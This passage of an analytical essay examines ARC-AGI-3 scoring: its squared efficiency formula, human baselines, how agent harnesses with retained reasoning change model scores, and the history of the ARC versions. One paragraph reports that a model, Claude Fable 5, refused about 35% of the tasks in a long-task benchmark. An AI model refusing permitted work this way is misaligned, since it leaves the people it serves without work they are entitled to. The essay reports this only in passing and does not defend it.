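*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²),

and for any other level it is zero. Later levels count more: level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. If the agent completes the first *k* of *n* levels, the environment score is the smaller of two numbers:

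- the weighted average of the level scores, (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)
- the weighted share of levels completed, (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

The total score is the plain average over all environments.

Suppose an agent completes four of five levels and takes twice the baseline number of actions on each. Every completed level scores (1/2)² = 0.25, so the environment score is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15 = 16.7%. The limit from the second number is 10/15, or 66.7%, and has no effect here. Adding the rules one at a time shows how 80% of the levels becomes 16.7% of the credit:

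| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of levels completed | 80% |
| With later levels weighted more | 66.7% |
| With each level multiplied by *h*/*a* | 33.3% |
| With that ratio squared | 16.7% |

(The technical report also uses five levels in its examples, although its own design rules require at least six, and the public environments have six to ten. Five of six levels at the same pace would score 17.9%.)

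The report prints the level formula differently, as min(1.15, *h*/*a*)². Squaring the cap would let a level earn up to 132%, but the surrounding text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* and *Schema* both square the ratio before applying the cap, so the printed formula is almost certainly an error.

The difference matters only for agents that score near 100%. If an agent earns the maximum on the first four of five levels, it can still score 100% for the environment while taking about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level under the documented rule, or 68% more under the printed formula. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a score of 100% as meaning that the AI matched or beat the human baseline on every level. Under either version of the formula, though, an agent can fall short of the baseline on one level and still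 score 100%.

The foundation deliberately introduced this slack on April 14, 2026. The cap had been 100%, so a player who beat the baseline on almost every level but was slow on one fell short of a perfect score. The same day, the foundation changed the baseline from the second-best human on each level to the median (ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026)). On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could lock a player out of the shortest route, which lowered their score heavily when the baseline came from a very efficient run. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

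Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think and run code without lowering its score. In one of *Schema*'s examples, the agent expanded 2,496 positions inside its own model of the game before settling on a 15-step plan, and only those 15 steps would count. This fits Chollet's definition, which concerns how much experience a learner needs rather than how much computation. But it also means that a high score can come from very long deliberation, while the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratchpad. The testers also had a reason to act quickly, since they earned $5 for each environment they finished in a 90-minute session and nothing extra for using fewer moves. More patient players might have set a stricter baseline.

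### What "humans score 100%" means

The foundation launched version 3 with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%" (ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026)), but the two numbers measure different things. The human figure means that at least two testers completed each environment. The AI figure is an efficiency score that a model has to earn by itself in every environment, with no credit for environments that other models could solve.

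The human data that ARC Prize released in April 2026 cover 342 plays of the 25 public environments, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten players who tried R11L finished it, but only two of 14 finished BP35 and two of 12 finished SP80. In 15 of the 25 environments, fewer than half of the players finished. The designers meant the public environments to be easier than the private ones, so completion rates on the private sets are probably lower.

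According to the same data, the average human score over the 25 environments can be at most about 64%. An environment score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and ARC Prize lists the levels completed in the ten best plays of each environment. The 64% figure assumes that every unlisted play got as far as those lists and the number of full solves allow, and that every player was perfectly efficient. The true average must be lower, because many players took more actions than the baseline.

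OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure because the article defends a model that had scored badly, but 48% is well below the ceiling. The forum user momom2 had guessed 40 to 80% from the report's charts, and the ceiling rules out the upper part of that range.

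The baseline for each level is the median action count among the people who completed it, so it excludes those who failed. With an even number of players, it is the slower of the middle two. Only two runs count toward the baseline on the last level of SP80, so the slower one sets it, and this level carries 6/21, or 29%, of the environment's score. The levels with the most weight are therefore often the ones whose baselines come from the fewest and strongest players.

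Even people who finish a game may score well below 100%. In the data from Liu and colleagues, successful players averaged about 950 actions per game, 39% more than the average of 685 for the official baselines listed in *Schema*. A player who exceeded the baseline by 39% on every level would score only 52%. The two averages are only roughly comparable, because Liu and colleagues allowed an hour per game, asked for detailed commentary rather than speed, and had a different mix of games.

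Earlier versions had a similar gap between what a panel can solve and what a typical person can. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on version 1's public evaluation tasks, although for 99% of the tasks, at least one of the ten workers assigned succeeded. Version 2 required two people to solve each task within two attempts, and an average of nine or ten people tried each one.

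The testing supports the claim that humans can solve every environment, but a comparison of typical performance should use the average tester's score. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scores about 48%, while a model at launch scored less than 1%. That gap was very large, but a model could outscore the average tester long before it reached 100%.

### How squaring hides partial success

The foundation squares the ratio because it considers half credit too generous for an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person. With squaring, that agent earns 25%, one that takes three times as many actions earns 11%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. This discourages brute force, but it also means that an agent that completes every level of every environment at three times the human count gets a total of 11%, which many readers would take to mean that it fails nearly every level.

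momom2 objects that this design, together with the heavy weight on late levels, makes the score informative only near human performance. That is right about the middle of the scale, but it can't explain the results at launch. Official runs stop once an agent has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so any completed level earns at least 4% of its weight. The best model in the report's launch table scored 0.5%. The levels it completed can therefore have carried at most 0.5/4, or 12.5%, of the total weight, which is less than the first two levels of a six-level game. Models really were failing almost everything under the official test conditions, and a gentler formula would not have changed that much.

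The action limit can lower a score more than the squaring does, because levels come in order and an agent stopped on level 2 never reaches level 3. The foundation expects the limit to make a negligible difference, since a level that takes more than five times the baseline would earn under 4% anyway. But suppose an agent needs six times the baseline on level 2 of a five-level game and would match the baseline on every other level. It would score 87% without the limit and 6.7% with it.

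An early cutoff would underrate an agent that is slow to discover a game's rules but quick to use them. This pattern is plausible, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a frontier model understands a game's rules, it generally plays within the range of human efficiency.

Very different agents can also get the same score. The agent in the worked example completed four of five levels at half the human efficiency and scored 16.7%. Another agent would also score 16.7% if it matched the human baseline on level 1, took 15% more actions than the baseline on level 2 and completed no further levels. The first agent has learned most of the game but wastes moves, while the second plays efficiently until it meets something it can't work out. Publishing the number of levels completed separately from the efficiency on those levels would show developers which of these problems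 they need to fix.

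## How the software around a model changes its score

Official ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% in one that OpenAI built. The model, games and scoring rule were the same, and the main difference was how much information the model could retain between moves.

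### What a harness supplies

A language model keeps nothing between requests. Each time the model has to act, the harness sends it a block of text, reads an action from the model's reply, passes the action to the game and adds the result to the next block. If the harness leaves something out of a block, the model has to work it out again or do without it.

In the setup OpenAI examined, the model saw its past moves and brief notes, but not the private reasoning it had written before each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, each grid takes 4,096 characters, so the history had room for about 42 grids. If a model matched the average human baseline of 685 actions per game, with one grid per action, it would see only the last 6% of the game by the end.

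Many harnesses also supply tools. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills, start helper agents and revise its own instructions. The Schema harness lets a model write and run its own simulation of each game. ARC Prize leaves such tools out of its official tests and tells the model only that it is playing a game, that it should win and how to format its reply. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions rewording these instructions to invite the model to carry notes forward.

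Finally, the harness sets the effort level, which controls how much a model reasons before replying, and it can stop a run that takes too many actions or costs too much. Running Claude Opus 4.8 on the 55 semi-private games cost more than $10,000, and the model scored 1.5%. ARC Prize responded by planning a maximum cost per game. Such a limit is more restrictive for a model that has to repeat the same reasoning at every move.

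The provider's software can change which model answers. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The evaluators compared Fable 5 with other models twice, once on tasks it had answered alone and once on tasks where Opus 4.8 had contributed.

### One model under two setups

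OpenAI changed one setting to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and another to summarize the history when it grew too long instead of cutting off its beginning, which is called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol then produced about a sixth as much output, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every turn. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

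Because the score squares action efficiency, an agent could nearly triple its score by completing the same levels with about 40% fewer actions. OpenAI reports a score only for the two settings together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

ARC Prize later ran a similar comparison itself, using GPT-6 Astra and the semi-private games. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's features to preserve hidden reasoning and to compact long histories.

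| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the adapter adds 36 points at max, 45 at high and 60 at medium. More effort raised scores much higher under the Standard harness and lowered the cost, because Astra needed fewer moves and therefore fewer requests. Under the adapter, more effort made almost no difference. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that Astra scored 96.7% under the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best Standard result.

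The most likely explanation is that the model spent much of its extra reasoning under the Standard harness reconstructing what it had already worked out. That would fit OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. But scores this close to 100% can't show whether more reasoning would help under the adapter on harder games.

The adapter also made Astra more efficient on games it could solve with either harness. Constantin reports that Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level with both harnesses, and that on these the adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and ran about 3.66 times as fast. Limiting the comparison to shared successes matters because a harness that gives up early could otherwise look efficient.

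Astra needed both its own abilities and a harness with memory features, so Constantin's title goes too far in crediting the harness and not the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two memory features in OpenAI's experiment and reached only 38.3%. That score was on the public games, so the comparison with Astra is rough, but a 60-point difference is hard to attribute to the choice of games.

Results from late 2026 extend the comparison to other companies. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but only the Standard score, 81.2%, for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and doesn't name the harness, which was presumably the adapter.

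| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumed) | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points under the Standard harness, but Astra leads by about two points under the adapters. The models gain such different amounts from the switch that no single correction for the harness would turn one column into the other.

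### Comparisons that mix setups

When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI announced that it "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The figure spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in Constantin's own outlet, as she acknowledges. But Astra had used the adapter and Sol the Standard harness. When both use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which narrows the gap from 92 points to 55. That is still a huge improvement for two months. Sol's score on the semi-private games with an adapter is missing, and it would show how much better Astra is when both models have memory.

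ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to report results from the two harnesses separately and label them clearly. But its *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column without labeling the harness for either score. A plot of that column over time would therefore mix improvements in the models with improvements in the harnesses.

Another mismatch arose in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 held the record. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Opus 5 scored in ARC Prize's official test. Sol played the public games in OpenAI's harness, while Opus 5 played the semi-private games in ARC Prize's. The article also contrasts the 38.3% with Sol's official 7.8%, which makes the gain look nearly fivefold, although it was threefold on the same public games.

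Correcting for the different games isn't possible either, because ARC Prize's documents conflict on which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as harder, whereas the testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's lower score on the semi-private set fits the first description, but one model's score isn't enough to settle which description is right.

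Even one model in one harness can get several scores. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published version gave 99.99%. OpenAI called such adjustments normal. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better run. The change is tiny, but choosing the best of several runs after seeing the results pushes the score upward, especially when the runs vary more.

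### One neutral setup or each provider's own

ARC Prize's original argument for a neutral setup was that a benchmark for AI shouldn't measure the human intelligence that went into the harness. To demonstrate the danger, the foundation released a harness that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game, as it would even with the weakest model attached.

The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses. They worked with three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and the foundation then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with one of these, the Duke harness. On BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

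*ARC-AGI-3* draws two conclusions. The first is that models can read the grids and reply in the required format, since otherwise no strategy could have produced 97.1%, and this seems right, at least for TR87. The second is that gains from engineered harnesses on games their designers have seen don't carry over to unseen ones. The two results don't support this, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, and the 97.1% shows that a harness can help on an unseen game. The results do show that the harness helps much more on some games than on others, so an average gain across games is a poor predictor of the gain on the next one.

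A specialized harness can greatly raise a modest model's score. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built a contest system on the open-source model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which he compressed to run offline on one graphics card. The agent tries short batches of moves to test its guesses about a game's rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files that remain available when its context fills up. The system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% under the Standard harness. This doesn't show that Qwen is the stronger model, because a good part of the result comes from the engineering. Frieder credits many choices in design, training and computing.

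The argument for testing each model in its provider's own setup rests partly on ARC Prize's policy of giving people and AI the same testing procedure as far as possible. Human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI also trains its models to work with retained reasoning and deploys them that way in its products, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests the model under conditions that most of its users never encounter.

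The same software can also suit one provider better than another. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older style of programming interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the official comparison with Claude was less neutral than it appeared.

Chollet replied that he rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use and that the provider didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3. He says different settings create "a potential parity issue", but he accepts that if testers clearly report settings and costs.

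This is a sensible rule, but outsiders can enforce only part of it. They can check whether a setting is available to every customer, but they can't easily tell what the provider developed it for, or whether the provider trained its compaction feature on thousands of similar games. Testers also can't see the preserved reasoning, so a replay of the game shows what the model did but not everything it carried forward.

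A harness would be hard to keep neutral because providers keep building useful harness features into their products. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought, which began as an outside technique for getting models to reason step by step. OpenAI later built the idea into its model o1. Features that count as outside help for one generation of models may come with the next by default, even if the test's code never changes.

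ARC-AGI-3 was designed to measure how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar game compared with a person. The provider's setup seems better for that purpose, because coping with the loss of earlier reasoning isn't part of what the benchmark was meant to test. The Standard harness instead measures how well a model plays when it has to decide what to write down for later, which is a useful skill for agents whose work is too long to fit in their context. It also still separates the leading models, whose scores span 31 points there and fewer than three under the adapters. But some of that spread presumably comes from note-taking, so the ranking probably doesn't reflect learning ability alone.

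### Reporting a grid of results

Instead of choosing one harness, testers can run several models under each of several harnesses and publish every result. The score in each cell of such a grid is then the sum of four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + remainder

The model effect is the difference between a model's average score across harnesses and the overall average. The harness effect is the same difference for a harness's average score across models. The remainder, which neither effect explains, is large when particular models suit particular harnesses.

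In the grid of late-2026 results, the three models average 67.1% under the Standard harness and 98.4% under the adapters, a difference of 31 points. Averaged over both setups, the best and worst models are 16 points apart. The harness accounts for 74% of the variance among the six scores and the model for 13%, with 12% left over. These shares apply only to this grid. All three models are near the frontier, and adding a much weaker one would raise the share explained by the choice of model.

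Part of the remainder may be luck. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so we can't separate a model's fit with a harness from ordinary variation between runs. Two or three runs per cell would help, even if testers could afford them for only a few models. The choice of games also adds uncertainty. With 55 games, the standard error of a score near 70% can be as large as six points. Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over Astra is therefore much less certain than Astra's 30-point gain from the adapter.

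The grid should include at least one older model. Running GPT-5.6 Sol with the adapter on the semi-private games would have provided the result missing from the comparison with Astra. When a new harness replaces an old one, testers should run some models under both so readers can see how much of the next jump in scores comes from the new harness.

Each cell should also include the amount of computing used, because similar scores can require very different amounts. The Strands Agents team, which makes an agent toolkit, reports that its agent's research method reached ARC-AGI-3 scores similar to those of Schema and another specialized harness, WorldModeler, with 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. The method keeps the full history in an outside log and retrieves only the parts it needs. The team has a product to promote, but others can check the claim by counting billed tokens themselves.

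A limit on cost or computing time can replace a cost column if it applies equally to every system. Frieder's system was limited to nine hours on one specified graphics card. ARC Prize limits commercial models to $10,000 per run, but all eight Astra runs in the table above cost more than that, from $17,332 to $48,090. If ARC Prize had enforced its limit, both harnesses would have had to stop early or use fewer requests, and the scores might have been quite different.

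The last requirement is to freeze the harness before its designers see the test items. Bedi (2026) describes an open-source project in which agents learn the public games from one another. An agent running on GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels with a score of 100%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using manuals that the first agent had written. The result demonstrates well how agents can pass on knowledge, but it does not measure how quickly Gemini learns an unfamiliar game, because the manuals had already explained the games.

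Freezing has to cover everything that could carry such knowledge: code, instructions, stored notes, tool settings and the effort level. Designers can give the testers a dated copy to run on games the designers have never seen. The agent may remember what it learns during a game, as a person would, but the testers should clear its memory before a repeat run. If the designers change the harness after seeing the results, the new version should get its own row in the grid and a new set of games.

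## What ARC-AGI scores have tracked since 2019

Scores from different versions of ARC-AGI, or from different harnesses, don't belong on one curve. Three runs of results are consistent enough to show change over time:

| Version | Systems and tasks | Best scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contest systems, private puzzles | about 20% (2020), 33% (start of 2024), 53.5% (end of 2024) |
| 2 | Contest systems, private puzzles | under 5% (early 2025), 24% (November 2025), 91% (December 2026) |
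| 3 | Commercial models, semi-private games, ARC Prize's own harness | 0.5% (March 2026), 7.8% and then 30.2% (July), 62.7% (September), 81.2% (December) |

Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, while commercial models run on their makers' servers. The scores in the version 3 row aren't fully comparable with each other, because ARC Prize adjusted its scoring and reworded its instructions to models along the way.

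Version 3's scoring formula makes its curve steeper. An agent that finished every level would score 7.8% if it took 3.6 times the baseline number of actions, and 81% if it took 1.11 times the baseline. A threefold gain in efficiency could therefore produce the whole rise since July, although some of the rise surely came from completing more levels.

### Version 1 and the first reasoning models

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner's program tried combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced all the examples in a puzzle. Most solvers worked this way for the next three years, while language models grew much larger and improved on most other tests. In 2024, teams had success with test-time training, which trains a network further on the few examples in each new puzzle before it answers.

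The larger jump came from outside the contest in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75% on version 1, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). It was an early reasoning model, a type of model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

*ARC-AGI-3* calls version 1 of ARC-AGI "the only benchmark to precisely identify" the arrival of fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems rather than recall answers) in leading AI systems. The paper's best evidence is that language models without extended reasoning still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026. If scores had only tracked the size or age of models, the newest models without extended reasoning would have done well by then.

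Results outside ARC-AGI also support the claim that something important had changed. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARC Prize 2025* that reasoning systems later earned gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect result at that year's ICPC, a programming contest for university students. Scores on version 1 had risen months earlier, so anyone who took the December result seriously had some warning of these successes.

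The foundation's claim that version 1 was the only benchmark to detect the change is harder to defend, because the foundation doesn't compare it with how other difficult tests moved in the same months. Contest scores also rose by 20 points during 2024, but that was because teams were adapting small networks to each puzzle. The change showed up in the high scores of general-purpose models and would not have been visible from contest scores alone.

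### When a strong model scores 7.8%

A useful test of an ability should also give low scores only when the ability is missing. The most awkward case is GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on version 3 in July 2026. OpenAI reports that the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory open since the 1970s. The conjecture states that any network in which no single link holds two parts together has a collection of loops that passes along every link exactly twice. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the model's ARC score "scandalous" given how good it was at other things.

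A low score on version 3 therefore did not mean that a model reasoned badly in general. It may not even have meant that the model was bad at learning new games, since Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning.

Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, is a more extreme example, with a score of 0.4% in the official test. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which the model builds a working simulation of each game, predicts the result of every batch of moves and keeps notes. With this harness, GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the public games and completed 118 of their 183 levels. Nvidia's team built the harness for ARC-AGI-3 and tested it on public games, so 50.2% is a generous figure. Still, the official score didn't show that the model could complete most of the levels with better support.

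The same experiment is more favorable to the benchmark as a way to rank models, because GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 in both setups. Sol scored 85.1% in Nvidia's harness, 35 points more than GPT-5.5. It also led in the official test, by 7.8% to 0.4%, although both models scored far lower there.

OpenAI also mentions that Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed and a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. These impressive results don't show much about learning from scratch, because players have been writing guides to FireRed for two decades and Slay the Spire 2 is the sequel to a popular game. ARC-AGI-3 removes that kind of prior knowledge. Even with its memory restored, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, so the weakness was real but much smaller than it appeared from the 7.8% score.

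Researchers also disagree about which ability the games strain most. The foundation concluded from its harness experiments that reading the grids isn't the obstacle, whereas *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines version 3 scores. The foundation's evidence comes from one game, so it doesn't show how much perception limits scores on the others. People see a colored picture, while the models in OpenAI's account received each frame as text. If perception matters a lot, some of the rise in scores since March comes from models getting better at turning text into objects rather than at working out rules.

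Recordings of the runs can reveal problems that the score doesn't show. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and found three recurring kinds of error. OpenAI says the foundation's analysis of GPT-5.5 prompted it to examine Sol's attempts, and it then traced much of Sol's confusion to the discarded reasoning. The same cause may partly explain the errors that the foundation attributed to the earlier models.

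### Training on look-alike puzzles

A rise in scores can also overstate how much models have improved. When version 3 launched in March 2026, The Decoder described versions 1 and 2 as effectively saturated, largely because of the software developers had built around models. The foundation suspects that training on puzzles that closely resemble the private ones also contributed.

Developers can train models on synthetic ARC puzzles because the solutions are easy to check. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles and solve them, keeps the solutions that a program confirms, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, nearly any private puzzle will be close to one the model has practiced, so the model only has to adapt slightly, which reasoning models can do. Chollet and colleagues call this knowledge overfitting.

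ARC Prize's (2025) main evidence of overfitting is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's color code without being told it. This shows that the model was exposed to ARC material, but it is weak evidence of deliberate training on look-alike puzzles. The version 1 puzzles have been public since 2019, and a model could have learned the code from the many web pages and programs that discuss or display them. Knowing that 3 stands for green also doesn't solve a puzzle. ARC Prize acknowledges that it doesn't know whether the overfitting was intentional and isn't sure how much it helped.

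The contest offers clearer evidence that the method works. NVARC, the Nvidia team that won in 2025, combined heavy use of synthetic puzzles with test-time training. Its model had only four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and scored 24% on unseen private puzzles. The contest allows this heavy use of synthetic puzzles, but Chollet warned about it in 2019.

Version 3 is only a rough check on whether training on grid puzzles inflated the commercial models' version 2 scores. Models with inflated scores should do badly when the format changes, and in March every leading model scored below 1%. But version 3 also requires exploration, memory and working out the goal, so models without inflated scores could have done just as badly. A better check would keep version 2's rules and change only how the puzzles look.

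The foundation can't rule out similar training for version 3 because it can't inspect a company's training data, though it can keep specialized harnesses off its official leaderboard. The private games mostly use different rules from the public ones, so a developer would have to generate a much wider range of games to cover them. That makes training on look-alike games more expensive, and a model trained on so many games might have learned something fairly general.

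### Small specialists and general agents

Some systems get respectable ARC scores but can do almost nothing else. Chollet and colleagues describe two from the 2025 contest. CompressARC trains a randomly initialized network with 76,000 parameters on a single puzzle, to search for the shortest description of that puzzle's examples. The Tiny Recursive Model has seven million parameters and repeatedly revises its answer. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes another small network, which Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

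| System | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's network | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |

All three score five or six times lower on version 2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reviews 82 approaches to the three versions, and its central finding is this kind of drop. The drop is partly due to the test's design, because the foundation made version 2 to require more reasoning steps than version 1.

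Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program that solves some puzzles without a neural network, by searching for short rules that explain the examples. It solves 13.33% of version 2's public puzzles at $0.000035 each. When it was combined with NVARC's system, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, above the 24% that NVARC had scored on the private puzzles in 2025.

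By late 2026, Faisal reports, a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on version 2's public leaderboard. A year earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had been the best verified commercial model, with 37.6%. Both scores appear to come from the same semi-private set of 120 puzzles, which gives each a standard error of about four points, so the two-point difference means very little. Yet Opus 4.5 could write software and solve some research-level mathematics problems, which nobody would expect of the small model.

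Interpreting an ARC score therefore requires knowing what kind of system produced it. A high enough score from a general-purpose model that nobody prepared for the test probably shows a broad ability, while the same score from a purpose-built system shows only that its designers found a good way to solve grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels contest entries as purpose-built, but people tend to omit the label when they quote the score.

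This distinction became less clear in the 2026 contest, where systems built on large language models placed near the top on version 2. Yi-Chia Chen won that track with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. Frieder used the same language model and agent software for both tracks, scoring 87.22% on version 2's public leaderboard and 75.56% on version 3. In his version 2 system, several agents independently write programs that transform the grids and test them on the examples. Another agent then inspects and revises their answers.

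The main parts of Frieder's system work on both puzzles and games, which makes it better evidence of broad ability than a system that handles only grids. But he also fitted it closely to the contest. He compressed the model, trained a helper model on recorded runs to speed it up, and in one submission per track used weights he had trained further with reinforcement learning. Because so many choices contributed at once, we can't say how much of the contest's rise from 24% to 91% came from better open models and how much from better engineering.

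In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching the Grand Prize's accuracy target on puzzles of this format, whereas matching human efficiency would take new ideas. Entrants met the accuracy target within a year, which supports the claim about engineering.

Among commercial models, the jump on version 3 from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks more like a gain in the ability the games were built to measure. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Shorthand is especially useful in the Standard harness, so some of the 55-point gain may reflect better note-taking. A model that had only practiced similar games might also write good rules, but it would still have to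 work out which ones applied to a new game.

### Are the goalposts moving?

Critics of the series can point out that each time AI does well on a version, the foundation builds another that AI fails and still says AGI is out of reach. They can argue that this claim isn't a scientific finding because no possible result would disprove it.

The foundation replies that the series measures the gap between human and AI abilities, which by definition moves as AI improves. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". He also regards solving ARC as necessary but not sufficient for AGI, so on this view a perfect score on one version was never meant to show that AGI had arrived.

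This reply is consistent, but Chollet gave his criterion in the post that announced o3's result, just as version 1 was being beaten. Before that, the foundation had promoted version 1 as the most important unsolved benchmark in AI. The criterion also means that only repeated failure to build a new version can confirm AGI, and that no score on any version can, including the 100% that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved on version 3 with its provider's adapter.

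The foundation could at least measure that failure by reporting, for each new version, the share of human-solvable candidate tasks that the best current models fail. A fall toward zero would show the gap closing, and the measure wouldn't depend on any one version's scoring scale.

How long each version lasts is a cruder measure. Version 1 lasted about five years before o3-preview passed 75%. Version 2 lasted about a year before The Decoder called it effectively saturated, and version 3 lasted a little over five months before Astra reached 99.9% with an adapter. Some of this acceleration is a result of more effort rather than more ability, since few large developers paid attention to ARC in its early years and four were reporting scores on it by 2025.

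Maintaining the gap between human and AI scores has also meant giving people more demanding tasks. An average puzzle took people ten times as long in version 2 as in version 1, and successful players of version 3 needed a median of 8.1 minutes for a whole game. The average person scored 64% on version 1's public evaluation puzzles and 60% on version 2, and OpenAI estimates the figure for version 3 at 48%. These scores come from different groups and scoring rules, so they only suggest that people find the newer tasks harder to solve. If they do, this general increase in difficulty partly explains why the tasks remain hard for AI.

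Version 4 will make the "easy for humans" rule even harder to keep. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and aim it at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Most people can make progress in a simple game within minutes, but it's far from obvious that they can invent something on demand. A person or program also has to judge whether an idea is new, which is much harder than checking whether a player has finished a level.

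The mathematician Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the contest's organizers said the proof drew on the abilities that version 3 tests: goal-setting, planning, memory and exploration. If a model that can do this scored near zero on version 4, the result would repeat the puzzle of GPT-5.6 Sol on a larger scale.

### Which uses of the score hold up

The ARC-AGI series has been most useful for finding gaps in models' abilities. Version 1 results showed a gap that larger models alone did not close, and version 3 results showed how much models depended on keeping their earlier reasoning. The Decoder credits the first two versions with pushing developers toward reasoning and adaptation. They probably had some influence, but developers also had strong commercial reasons to build models that were better at mathematics and code.

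ARC-AGI scores can rank models tested on the same version with the same harness, until the leaders approach the ceiling. Under the same conditions, they can also track progress, but only for general-purpose models. December's 81.2% on version 3 is good evidence of a large improvement since March, because models took the same kind of test throughout.

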